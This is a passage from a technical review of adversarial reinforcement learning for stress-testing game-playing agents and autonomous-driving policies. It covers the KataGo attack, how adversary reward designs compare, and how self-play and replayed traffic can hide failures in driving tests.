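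The method is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same zero-sum game to the control of small aircraft. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, argue that unrestrained adversaries keep driving the learner into states it can't recover from, where it learns little. For example, a walking robot that is constantly knocked over gets little practice at walking.

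One method subtracts a risk score from the adversary's reward. The score rises when, for example, the robot's torso drops below a threshold, so the adversary earns less for attacking a robot that is already falling. In a walking task with five random seeds, this gave higher and steadier returns than either ignoring the risk or attacking harder when the risk was high. This restraint helps in training, but in a test of a frozen policy it could hide the robot's inability to recover from a stumble while under attack.

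### Adversaries that never stand up

A successful zero-sum opponent can behave strangely. Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that had learned to compete in simulated robot contests through at least 680 million time steps of self-play. The adversary's reward depended only on the result, and was positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

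To find out why, the team hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the same adversary. Hiding the opponent didn't help the runner in general, because the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78% when it was hidden. The adversary had been winning through what the runner saw of its body, not by physically blocking the runner's way.

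A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't have this effect. The runner could cope with most strange behaviour, and only a directed search found the kind that made it fail.

The same method did worse in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one wrestler fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary. Against two other wrestlers, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary trained opponents did, so it hadn't found the worst case.

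### The attack on KataGo

The robots in those contests were not especially good at their games, so their failures could have been due to weak policies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) addressed this possibility by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

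The adversary could only play legal moves. During training, it could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights. It started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so the team began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. They then increased the number of positions KataGo could examine before each move.

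The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while stray enemy stones still stood inside KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules KataGo was set to use, that territory scored nothing. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so whether this is a serious defect depends on the rules.

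The team then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the modified program. This one used about 14% of KataGo's training computation and found a quite different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. The strategy also worked against the unmodified program:

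| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates are rough because they come from 50 games each (the 72% could plausibly be from 58% to 84%), but search clearly didn't remove the weakness. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

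Later versions of KataGo trained on such positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

### What the odd wins are evidence of

The adversary that beat KataGo is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs but has a winning strategy against one kind of opponent. Its wins therefore point to a specific defect in KataGo, whereas wins by a strong adversary might have shown only that KataGo had met a better player.

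The defect also extended beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help, and also beat Leela Zero. The adversary's win rates alone would have made the other programs look nearly safe, so it is worth also watching the episodes to work out what the opponent does.

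These win rates don't measure how often the failure would occur in ordinary use. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Afterwards, people used it against several programs. The defect hadn't changed, but a failure that had almost never occurred now occurred as often as opponents wanted. A 97% loss rate is alarming for a system that faces deliberate attackers, but for one that meets only ordinary users, it proves that a defect exists and is almost no help in estimating how many failures to expect.

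### From contests to driving

The zero-sum objective suits sumo and Go because the ego agent's reward depends on winning, which is what the tester cares about. Driving rewards also cover speed and comfort, so Fan and colleagues avoided this objective.

Minimising the ego agent's reward creates a further problem in cooperative games. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, tested agents in a game where two players collect coins and earn points when their colours match. They trained a zero-sum adversary against each of seven ego agents, whose scores in their original training had ranged from almost zero to 0.98. All seven scored exactly zero against their adversaries, which had learned to collect no coins. The test found the true worst case but could not distinguish a good agent from a useless one.

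Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*, because the adversary also ruins its own score in the original game. To prevent it, they allow only opponents whose behaviour would be a best reply to at least one possible partner. Refusing to collect coins is never a best reply, so the rule excludes it.

In a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare dishes together, an ego agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the restricted opponent. The ego agent had learned to assume that the cooks would always move around each other clockwise, but the opponent moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise is sensible, so the ego agent's failure to adapt to it is well worth knowing about. Unrestricted adversaries in the same kitchen tended instead to stand in front of the plates.

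The experiments didn't include driving. The rule would probably exclude a car that rams others for no gain, since ramming is a poor response to almost any kind of traffic. It is unclear whether the rule would leave enough dangerous but sensible driving to make a useful test.

### Disturbing a car's controls on an empty road

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the method of Pinto and colleagues to driving. On a straight three-lane road with no other traffic, the adversary interfered with the ego car's controls rather than driving a car itself.

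The ego car started in the middle lane at 10 m/s and had to stay there or move to another lane. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds, in 200 steps. At every step, the ego agent chose an acceleration of up to 3 m/s² in either direction and a steering angle of up to 20° to either side. The adversary could alter each by up to 20% of its maximum, which is 0.6 m/s² and 4°. The ego agent's reward at each step was

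$$r = 0.5\,r_v + 0.5\,r_\theta + 0.1\,r_\alpha + 0.2\,r_\phi + r_y$$

The terms are:

- $r_v$ rises with speed, from −1 to 1
- $r_\theta$ is −1 if the car points more than 45° away from the direction of the road, and 0 otherwise
- $r_\alpha$ and $r_\phi$ are penalties of up to 1 for accelerating and steering hard
- $r_y$ is 3 if the car is within 5 cm of the centre of its target lane; otherwise, it is 1 minus the distance from the centre in lane widths (3 m)

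If the car left the road, the reward was −5 and the run ended. Ma and colleagues count this as a collision, even though the car did not hit anything.

With these numbers, a zero-sum adversary can gain more by keeping the car slightly off centre for a whole run than by sending it off the road halfway through. Holding the car 6 cm from the centre of the lane lowers $r_y$ from 3 to 0.98, so the ego agent loses 404 points over 200 steps. If the car drives perfectly for 100 steps and the adversary then sends it off the road, the ego agent loses at most 3.5 points for each of the remaining 100 steps, plus the penalty of 5, or 355 in total.

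Ma and colleagues report three problems with the zero-sum version:

- The ego agent became too cautious and performed poorly.
- Some ego agents failed so much early in training that they never recovered, and settled into bad driving.
- The adversary nearly always applied the largest disturbance it could. The ego agent then adapted to that one pattern and coped badly with others.

Over-caution and early collapse can occur only while the ego agent is learning, so they don't affect tests of a frozen agent. Constant maximum disturbance can also affect tests, because the tester sees what happens at the limit of the adversary's powers but not whether a much weaker disturbance would have been enough to cause a failure.

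To discourage this, Ma and colleagues added a restraint reward. The adversary earned 3 points per step for keeping its disturbance of the acceleration below the limit, and another 3 for doing the same with the steering. Early in training, almost any disturbance makes the ego agent fail, so the adversary can keep its disturbances small and still collect these points. As the ego agent improves, the adversary has to give up some of the points to make it fail. Ma and colleagues tried several values for the reward and found that 3 worked best.

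They then compared five policies. One came from ordinary training without an adversary. The others combined two training methods with two rewards for the adversary, zero-sum and restrained. The first method was the alternating procedure of Pinto and colleagues. The second was *fictitious self-play*, in which each agent trains against an average of the other's past behaviour, so that neither has to chase the other's latest trick. They ran each policy 500 times per test and recorded its failure rate and its average reward, leaving out the penalty for failures. Only fictitious self-play with the restraint reward did well throughout:

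| Test | Result for fictitious self-play with restraint |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances with many extreme values | No failures; the ordinary policy was nearly as safe, but its reward fell faster |
| A new adversary trained against the frozen policy | No failures and a reward of about 400; the ordinary policy got rapidly worse as the adversary learned |
| Steering that can change by only 4.5° per step | Safer than the ordinary policy, with slightly less reward |
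| Different distances between the axles | Safer than the ordinary policy, with slightly less reward |

Most of the other adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. The authors think the adversaries used in training became too strong for the ego agent to recover from.

This is useful evidence against assuming that a harsher opponent is a better one, but it is not very precise. Ma and colleagues trained one network per method, so luck in a single training run may explain part of the difference. No failures in 500 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) support their general complaint in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, which also links the zero-sum version to over-cautious agents and unstable training. They report better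 results, including in highway merging, from a general-sum alternative whose adversary creates difficult but solvable situations.

### When to use this objective

Minimising the ego agent's reward works well when that reward measures almost exactly what the tester cares about, as it does in a game with a winner. It also makes sense when the opponent represents something with no aims of its own, such as wind or a worn steering system, and the tester can justify a limit on the opponent's strength. If the system will face real attackers, strange behaviour by the opponent is acceptable because attackers may behave just as strangely. Ordinary traffic meets none of these conditions very well.

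Several signs suggest that such a test has gone wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The ego agent's return falls but its crashes don't increase | The opponent is attacking speed or comfort | Split the lost return into its terms |
| The opponent's actions are nearly always at their limits | The limits decide the result | Lower them until the failures stop, and report that level |
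| A random or ordinary opponent does more damage | Training has stalled | Train longer and from more random seeds |
| Good and bad ego agents all get the same very low score | The opponent can make the task impossible | Restrict its powers or change its reward |
| Results differ greatly between random seeds | Some opponents are far from the worst case | Report the lowest return and the number of seeds |

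Testers can split the lost return into its terms without new training, as long as they record each term at every step. With the reward that Ma and colleagues used, this would show whether the car lost 400 points because the adversary forced it off the road or because the adversary kept it six centimetres from the centre of its lane.

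## Opponents rewarded for causing a crash

This kind of adversary earns a bonus only when a chosen failure happens, such as a collision. The ego agent's speed and comfort don't affect its reward, so it gains nothing by holding the ego car six centimetres off centre.

An adversary can also be rewarded for events other than a crash. *DeepQTest* (2023), a method for testing driving software, has separate rewards for a short time to collision, a small distance to obstacles and high jerk (an abrupt change in acceleration). An adversary rewarded for jerk will look for uncomfortable rides, which is fine if the tester wants to find those.

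### Building the reward

An adversary learns little from a bonus given only for a crash when crashes are rare. Wachi kept this kind of reward but changed how the opponents learned from it. The method credits the actions that contributed to a failure and samples failed and successful episodes separately, so that the rare kind isn't underrepresented in training.

Other testers add a guiding term, known as *shaping*. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary in a racing simulator with the reward

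$$r_t = 200\,c_t - d_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the adversary hits the ego car at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $d_t$ is the distance between them. Every step spent far away costs the adversary points, so it learns to chase the ego car. The best returns they report are 13,900 and 15,400, which would take at least 70 collision bonuses in one episode. The adversary was apparently paid again for each further step of contact, which is a reason to end the episode at the first crash.

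Rewarding closeness is riskier than penalising distance, because an adversary can collect the reward indefinitely without causing a crash. The car-following test in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* pays the lead car

$$r_t = \min(1/h_t,\ 100)$$

where $h_t$ is the headway, the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its current speed. The tested policies aim for a headway of 2 seconds, which pays 0.5 per step. An episode lasts up to 7,500 steps, so a lead car that never caused a crash would collect about 3,750 points. The moment of impact pays at most 100, and then the episode ends.

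The adversary benefits from crashing only because the discount factor is 0.99. At that value, rewards more than a few seconds away add little to the total, and ordinary driving earns about 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, ordinary driving would earn about 500, and the adversary might do better by keeping the follower close behind it for five minutes.

Rewards based on time to collision have a different flaw. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a reward of 100 for a collision and otherwise a reward equal to the relative speed of the two cars divided by the distance between them. The formula uses the absolute value of the relative speed, so a car moving away gets the same reward as one approaching at the same relative speed and distance. Counting only the speed at which the gap is closing would fix this.

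Penalties steer the adversary away from crashes that the tester doesn't want. Behzadan and Munir propose a second objective, the *induced collision*, in which the ego car should hit something other than the adversary. The adversary earns $C_T$ if the ego car crashes and loses $C_{adv}$ if it crashes itself. Ramming the ego car triggers both, so the adversary still gains from it unless $C_{adv}$ is at least as large as $C_T$.

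Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a graded version on a simulated highway:

- 1 if only the ego car crashes
- 0.5 if both cars crash
- −1 if only the adversary crashes
- 0 if neither does

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted an adversary that makes the ego car fail while driving properly itself. But if the adversary can ram the ego car at will, it is guaranteed a reward of 0.5. A subtler manoeuvre that earns 1 when it works and nothing otherwise is then worth trying only if it works more than half the time. The researchers report a drop in the ego car's reward but not how many crashes were of each type, so we can't tell which option the adversary chose more often.

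The sign of the collision term can also change with the purpose of the test. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the adversary loses 1 point for a collision in low-intensity tests and gains 1 point in high-intensity ones. It also loses points for leaving the road and for driving slower than 1 m/s. The speed penalty discourages it from parking in the way.

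### A collision-only adversary that alters observations

Fan and colleagues make the most detailed case for rewarding an adversary only for collisions. They argue that a zero-sum adversary may just make the trip slow or uncomfortable rather than cause a crash. Their method is called Intelligent General-sum Constrained Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (IGCARL).

Under the reward they give their own ego car, a zero-sum adversary that could either cause a crash halfway through an episode or hold the car stationary throughout would hold it stationary. At each step, the car earns its speed as a fraction of the maximum, 15 m/s, and loses 1 if it collides. At 12.6 m/s it earns 0.84 per step, or about 25 over a full episode of 30 steps. If a crash halfway through ends the episode, the car loses about 12.6 points of future reward plus the penalty of 1. It would lose all 25 if the adversary held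 it stationary throughout.

Fan and colleagues didn't train a zero-sum adversary for comparison, so their experiments don't test this argument. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) offers some indirect support. It describes attacks on simulated robots that had learned to stay within safety limits. One was a small car rewarded for going fast, with a cost for breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary. An attack designed to maximise this cost raised it from 0.16 to 184 per episode. The car's reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so the attack would have counted as a failure under a zero-sum objective.

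Another attack, which changed the robots' actions as much as possible, lowered their reward effectively but was poor at making them break the limits. In one task it did worse than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that losing reward may have kept the robots away from danger. The parallel with driving is loose, because the violations weren't crashes and the attack didn't minimise reward directly. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reports that attacks on multi-agent systems still mostly aim to lower reward rather than cause safety violations.

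IGCARL's adversary alters the ego car's observations rather than acting as another road user. These observations are the ego car's own speed and heading and the relative position and velocity of the six nearest cars. At each step, the adversary chooses a target acceleration for the ego car. An algorithm with access to the ego car's neural network then searches for a small change to the observations that will produce that acceleration, altering each value by at most $\epsilon$. Because the adversary learns by reinforcement, it can spread an attack over many steps.

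The test was a left turn across oncoming traffic. Fan and colleagues trained their own ego car alongside the adversary, with two constraints. When its observations were unaltered, the car had to choose actions that the adversary's network rated as unlikely to end in a crash. It also had to act similarly whether or not its observations had been altered. They compared this car with six other policies: PPO, SAC and TD3, which use ordinary reinforcement learning; SAC-Lag and FNI, which have built-in safety measures; and DARRL, which had trained against an adversary that plans only one step at a time. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each car completed the turn without a collision.

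| Policy | No attack | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

At the largest limit, the collision-only adversary made PPO crash in 99% of episodes. It did this without slowing the car down, as the average speed was slightly higher than without an attack (13.7 m/s against 13.1).

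IGCARL's advantage is harder to judge. The headline improvement of 27.9% is relative to DARRL's success rate at the largest limit, a difference of 19 percentage points. At the smallest limit, three of the other policies did better than IGCARL. IGCARL was also the only policy trained against this kind of adversary.

In the last two columns, IGCARL and DARRL both did better when the adversary's limit was 0.05 than when it was 0.03, although an adversary with the larger limit could have made any of the smaller changes. Unless Fan and colleagues retrained the cars for each limit, the adversary at 0.05 was well short of the worst case.

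These success rates are evidence about corrupted sensor data. They don't show how the cars would handle a driver who cuts in or runs a red light, because the other vehicles followed the simulator's standard traffic rules throughout. They are also better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary sensor faults. Fan and colleagues tried random noise too, and thought it might cause unpleasant rides rather than severe consequences.

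### Collisions compared with leaving the road

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) placed two ego cars and one car driven by an adversary at a T-junction in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The ego cars had learned from camera images to drive straight across, and the adversary was supposed to turn left.

Sharif and Marijan trained the adversary with two rewards. Both rewarded progress and speed, and added 0.05 for each step the adversary was off the road or outside its lane. One also added 5 for a collision. They describe the adversary without the collision bonus as maximising off-road steering, but the formula appears to reward the adversary's own steering, not that of the ego cars. If so, this adversary is rewarded for driving badly rather than for causing a crash.

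Each episode has an error rate from 0 to 1, and the table below shows the average over 50 episodes. These averages are not the share of episodes that contained an error. Each cell gives the value for the first ego car, then the second.

| Error | No adversary | Collision adversary | Off-road adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting another car | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| Hitting another object | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
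| Leaving the lane or road | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Seconds until first collision | none | 60 / 28 | 14 / 15 |

The adversary with no reward for collisions produced more of them, and sooner, than the adversary rewarded for them. The ego cars hit that adversary, each other and roadside objects. Sharif and Marijan think its wandering exposed the ego cars' cameras to unfamiliar but natural-looking images, while the collision adversary attacked more crudely.

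The result may have more mundane explanations. Each adversary trained for only 101 episodes, and the collision adversary's reward was still fluctuating at the end. Its episodes also stopped early after a collision, which left less time for the ego cars to hit anything else. The collision bonus may also have been too small. If speed is in metres per second, five steps at 10 m/s earn as much as a crash. The result is a good reason to try more than one objective, but it doesn't show that rewarding off-road driving is generally better.

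### The adversary that drove in circles

Even an adversary trained to hit the ego car can find an odd way of doing so. Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, also used CARLA. Their ego car had to follow a 1.4 km route, and the adversary started some distance ahead, facing it. The adversary's reward had six parts:

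- a reward for speed along the road towards the ego car
- a bonus for hitting the ego car and a penalty for hitting anything else
- a reward for being close to the ego car
- a penalty for straying too far from a planned route to the ego car's starting point
- a reward for approaching that starting point
- a penalty for steering hard

The last three terms are unrelated to crashing. Without them, the adversary learned to circle in the roadway at top speed, blocking the ego car's path. Gupta and colleagues expected this to produce many crashes but too little variety for training. The extra terms gave the adversary an incentive to drive along the road.

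An episode with a circling car is useful to test once, but not thousands of times. A tester who looks only at the number of crashes would never notice the repetition.

With the full reward, and in 100 trials against each car, the adversary hit the ego car that had trained alone 22 times and the two versions that had trained against it 34 and 28 times. The adversary had learned by attacking those two versions and had less practice against the car that had trained alone, so the higher counts don't show that adversarial training made the ego car worse. The difference between 22 and 28 could also easily be chance with so few trials.

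### Why ramming is a problem

An adversary that can drive freely often does best by ramming, as in the example with five manoeuvres, and ramming works on both good and bad drivers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that most generators of adversarial scenarios still treat the collision itself as the goal. These generators therefore mix crashes the tested system should have avoided with crashes no reasonable driving could have prevented.

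According to Behzadan and Munir's *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, their adversary came up behind the ego car at high speed, which made the crash extremely difficult to avoid. On a real road, the adversary would have been at fault.

The first check is how often the adversary itself crashes. If it crashes exactly as often as the ego car, every failure was a collision between the two, and ramming is the likely cause. If the ego car crashes much more often, it must sometimes hit barriers or third vehicles while the adversary drives away. A high failure rate alone, such as the 98.0% that Wachi's pure attacker reached, does not distinguish these cases.

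Equal crash counts don't prove that the adversary is ramming the ego car, though. When an ego car runs into the back of a braking adversary, both have crashed, and the ego car may well be at fault. The tester also needs to record which car struck which, and whether the adversary was steering or accelerating towards the ego car in the last second or two.

One remedy is to make ramming impossible. In the car-following test, the adversary stays ahead of the ego car on a straight road and controls only its own acceleration, between −6 and 2 m/s², so it can't swerve into the ego car or ram it from behind. Across 50,000 training episodes for each policy, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with a policy trained by imitation learning and 16 with one trained by reinforcement learning.

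The earlier scripted test had pointed the other way. Neither policy crashed in it, but the imitation policy never let the headway fall below 1.7 seconds, while the other let it fall to 1.1. The imitation policy therefore looked safer. The adversary exposed its flaw: whenever the headway exceeded 2 seconds, it kept accelerating to close the gap, even if the car in front was already braking. (The 16 collisions may understate the other policy's weakness, because the adversary found them only near the end of its training.)

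*ARC* (2021) uses the same testing framework and states that its limits on the adversary make every collision preventable. Filters that reward only valid crashes, like the one Humeniuk and colleagues use, restrict the adversary's movement less.

### When a crash bonus is the right choice

Behzadan and Munir intended their adversary to represent deliberate collisions, so it is not a flaw in their test that the adversary is at fault. Some drivers do ram other cars, and others are reckless enough to pose much the same danger. They compared two ego cars by how long each avoided a collision, which averaged 22 seconds for a car controlled by a conventional planning method and 51 seconds for one trained with reinforcement learning. The adversary hit both cars, but the extra time could matter to a passenger waiting for help.

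They also suggest measuring the damage to both vehicles. Heavy damage to the ego car puts its occupants in greater danger, and heavy damage to the adversary's car makes the attack expensive to carry out. An attack that destroys the adversary's car is probably less likely than one that leaves it able to drive off.

Severity is worth recording even when a crash was unavoidable. Suppose an adversary drives head-on at two ego cars, each travelling at 20 m/s. One brakes to 10 m/s before the impact and the other doesn't brake. Both count as failures, but the first car has only a quarter of the second's kinetic energy at impact. CARLA records the intensity of each collision, and Gupta and colleagues used this measure to compare ego cars in ordinary simulated traffic. The average intensity was 65.5% lower for the car trained longest against the adversary than for the one trained alone.

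A crash bonus therefore suits tests of deliberate attack, including attacks on sensors, and tests of how well a car limits the harm from a crash it can't prevent. It also works when the set-up keeps the adversary from earning the bonus through pointless crashes, as in the car-following test. It is a poor choice for a freely moving car meant to represent ordinary traffic, because the reward gives that car no reason to avoid crashing.

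## Opponents that pursue only their own goals

An opponent rewarded only for its own trip has an incentive to avoid crashes, but it can still cause trouble when it and the ego agent try to enter the same gap in traffic. Much of ordinary driving involves resolving such conflicts.

### Three kinds of traffic without an adversary

Testers use three set-ups in which no car gains from the ego agent's failure:

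- *Copies*: every car runs the ego agent's own policy, as in self-play. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a driving simulator, also counts training against earlier saved versions of the policy as self-play.
- *Best-response opponents*: the tester freezes the ego agent and trains a separate opponent to earn the highest return it can for itself.
- *Replayed or rule-based traffic*: the other cars follow recorded human trajectories or a fixed formula, and learn nothing.

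A best-response opponent with policy $\nu$ solves

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[G_{own} \mid \pi_{ego}, \nu\right]$$

Training an opponent to pursue only its own goals uses the same search as training an adversary, but maximises a different quantity. Self-play trains a single policy to do well when everyone else on the road uses it too, so there is no separate opponent policy $\nu$.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two cars reach a merge at the same moment, with the ego agent on the left. Each car can go or give way. A car scores 10 for going first, 8 for going second, 5 if both give way and −100 in a crash. In this country the car on the right has priority, and the replayed car is a recording of a human who came from the right and drove straight through.

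| Ego agent's habit | With a copy | With a best-response opponent | With the replayed car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | Both wait | Opponent goes first | Ego agent goes second |
| Always goes | Crash | Opponent gives way | Crash |
| Goes first when on the left | No problem | No problem | Crash |

The ego agent that always goes passes the best-response test. Its opponent would lose 100 by insisting and earns 8 by giving way, so it learns to give way, and the tester sees a safe car. A copy exposes the bully at once. (Self-play training would also cure it, so this fault is likelier in a policy trained some other way.)

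The third ego agent has learned the wrong convention, but testing it against either kind of learned opponent doesn't expose the problem. Copies of the agent follow the same convention, and a best-response opponent can learn it over thousands of episodes. A human driver meeting the car for the first time has had no chance to learn it.

The ego agent that always gives way never crashes, but it gets stuck when it meets a copy of itself. Against a best-response opponent, it always goes second, which is harmless at one merge but could keep it waiting indefinitely beside a steady stream of such cars. A tester who counts only collisions would give it a perfect score in all three columns.

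Wachi's failure rate of 3.4% came from a best-response opponent. Most of the recent evidence concerns the other two set-ups.

### Gigaflow's randomised drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published example of self-play driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One training run uses no human driving data and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

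A single neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, but the reward varies between agents. It combines terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The simulator draws the weights of these terms at random for each agent and gives them to the network as an input. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. An agent doesn't observe the other agents' weights, so it has to drive without being told which of those nearby are reckless.

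The figure of more than 3 million km between incidents, equal to 17.5 years of continuous driving, comes from much gentler traffic. For that evaluation, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights of all the road users to give priority to safety, reduced the random noise in their movements and let them choose actions more often. The result shows that careful drivers who share one policy can coordinate for a very long time. It isn't directly comparable with human crash rates, because people share the road with drunk and distracted drivers. (In the other direction, the simulator counts minor contacts that nobody would report to the police.)

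### Why copies hide failures

A self-play policy learns to drive as if all cars behave like the ones it trains with. If those cars, which are copies of itself, always brake when it pulls out, then pulling out is safe in training, and training reinforces the habit. The same network controls every car, so the bad habit of pulling out develops together with the braking that makes it safe.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play for 100 billion agent steps without randomising the reward weights, and tested versions saved during training on 1,000 difficult scenarios. With a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, the at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero throughout training when the other cars were copies of the policy. The rate was about ten times higher when the other cars were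 rule-based, and it did not fall steadily with further training. The gap between the two rates was even larger with a more elaborate reward that included terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

The rule-based cars used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that accelerates a car towards a target speed and slows it as the gap to the car ahead shrinks. IDM cars weren't aggressive and are among the most predictable drivers a simulator can offer, so the ego agent probably struggled because they didn't behave like copies of itself.

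Sisask and colleagues found a convention like the one in the merge example. They trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, an Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. The same policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

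The policy had evidently found some way of deciding who goes first that hardly depended on stop lines. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted crashes among copies of itself. The danger appears when a human on the main road expects priority and the policy, coming from the side road, doesn't give way.

Deadlocks can also stay hidden. In CARLA, the Tartu policies sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards them. The policy and the simulator's rule-based oncoming car both braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the deadlock. Gigaflow's cars resolve occasional gridlocks among themselves, perhaps partly because all of them have learned how.

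Very cautious traffic can also be difficult for a planner. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network with randomised reward weights to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. They tested a rule-based planner called PDM, which cannot change lanes, in each kind of traffic. The score requires the car to reach its goal without an at-fault collision or leaving the road. On the difficult scenarios, PDM scored 20.8 out of 100 among aggressive drivers, 14.0 among normal ones and 8.4 among cautious ones, which blocked its way while waiting for other cars. Rewarding an adversary for crashes would not encourage it to find this failure.

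### Replayed cars that cannot react

Replayed traffic shows how people drove on one occasion, but not how they would have driven if the ego agent had done something different. Suppose two cars were recorded moving off quickly at a green light, one behind the other. If the ego agent takes the place of the front car and moves off a second later, the replayed car behind drives into it, whereas a human driver would have waited.

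Cornelisse and colleagues therefore report two collision rates for their ordinary self-play policy in replayed traffic: 2.7% in total and 2.1% at fault. A collision is at fault if the other vehicle is in front of the ego agent at impact and the ego agent is moving towards it. The remaining 0.6 percentage points are mostly collisions of the kind just described, which inflate the total. The policy's 1.0% collision rate among copies of itself also counts every contact, so it is comparable only with the total.

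The rule for fault can also give the wrong result. If the ego agent cuts in too closely and the recorded car hits it from behind, the collision doesn't count as the ego agent's fault. But it may count as the ego agent's fault if a recorded car swerves in front of it and leaves it no time to brake. So 2.1% could be too low or too high, and the only way to find out is to watch the episodes.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched the collisions their driving policy had in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded scenes. There were 187 in 44,097 scenarios. The other cars followed recorded paths at speeds set by a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

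| Cause, as the researchers judged it | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Unavoidable behaviour of the rule-based traffic, such as swerving into the ego car | 104 |
| The scenario began with the ego car already in a collision | 78 |
| At fault and avoidable | 5 |

In nuPlan, another benchmark, the researchers attributed four of the policy's 15 collisions to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them. They were judging their own policy, but they released videos of every case so others can check their judgments. A raw collision count from either benchmark would have reflected the benchmark's traffic more than the policy.

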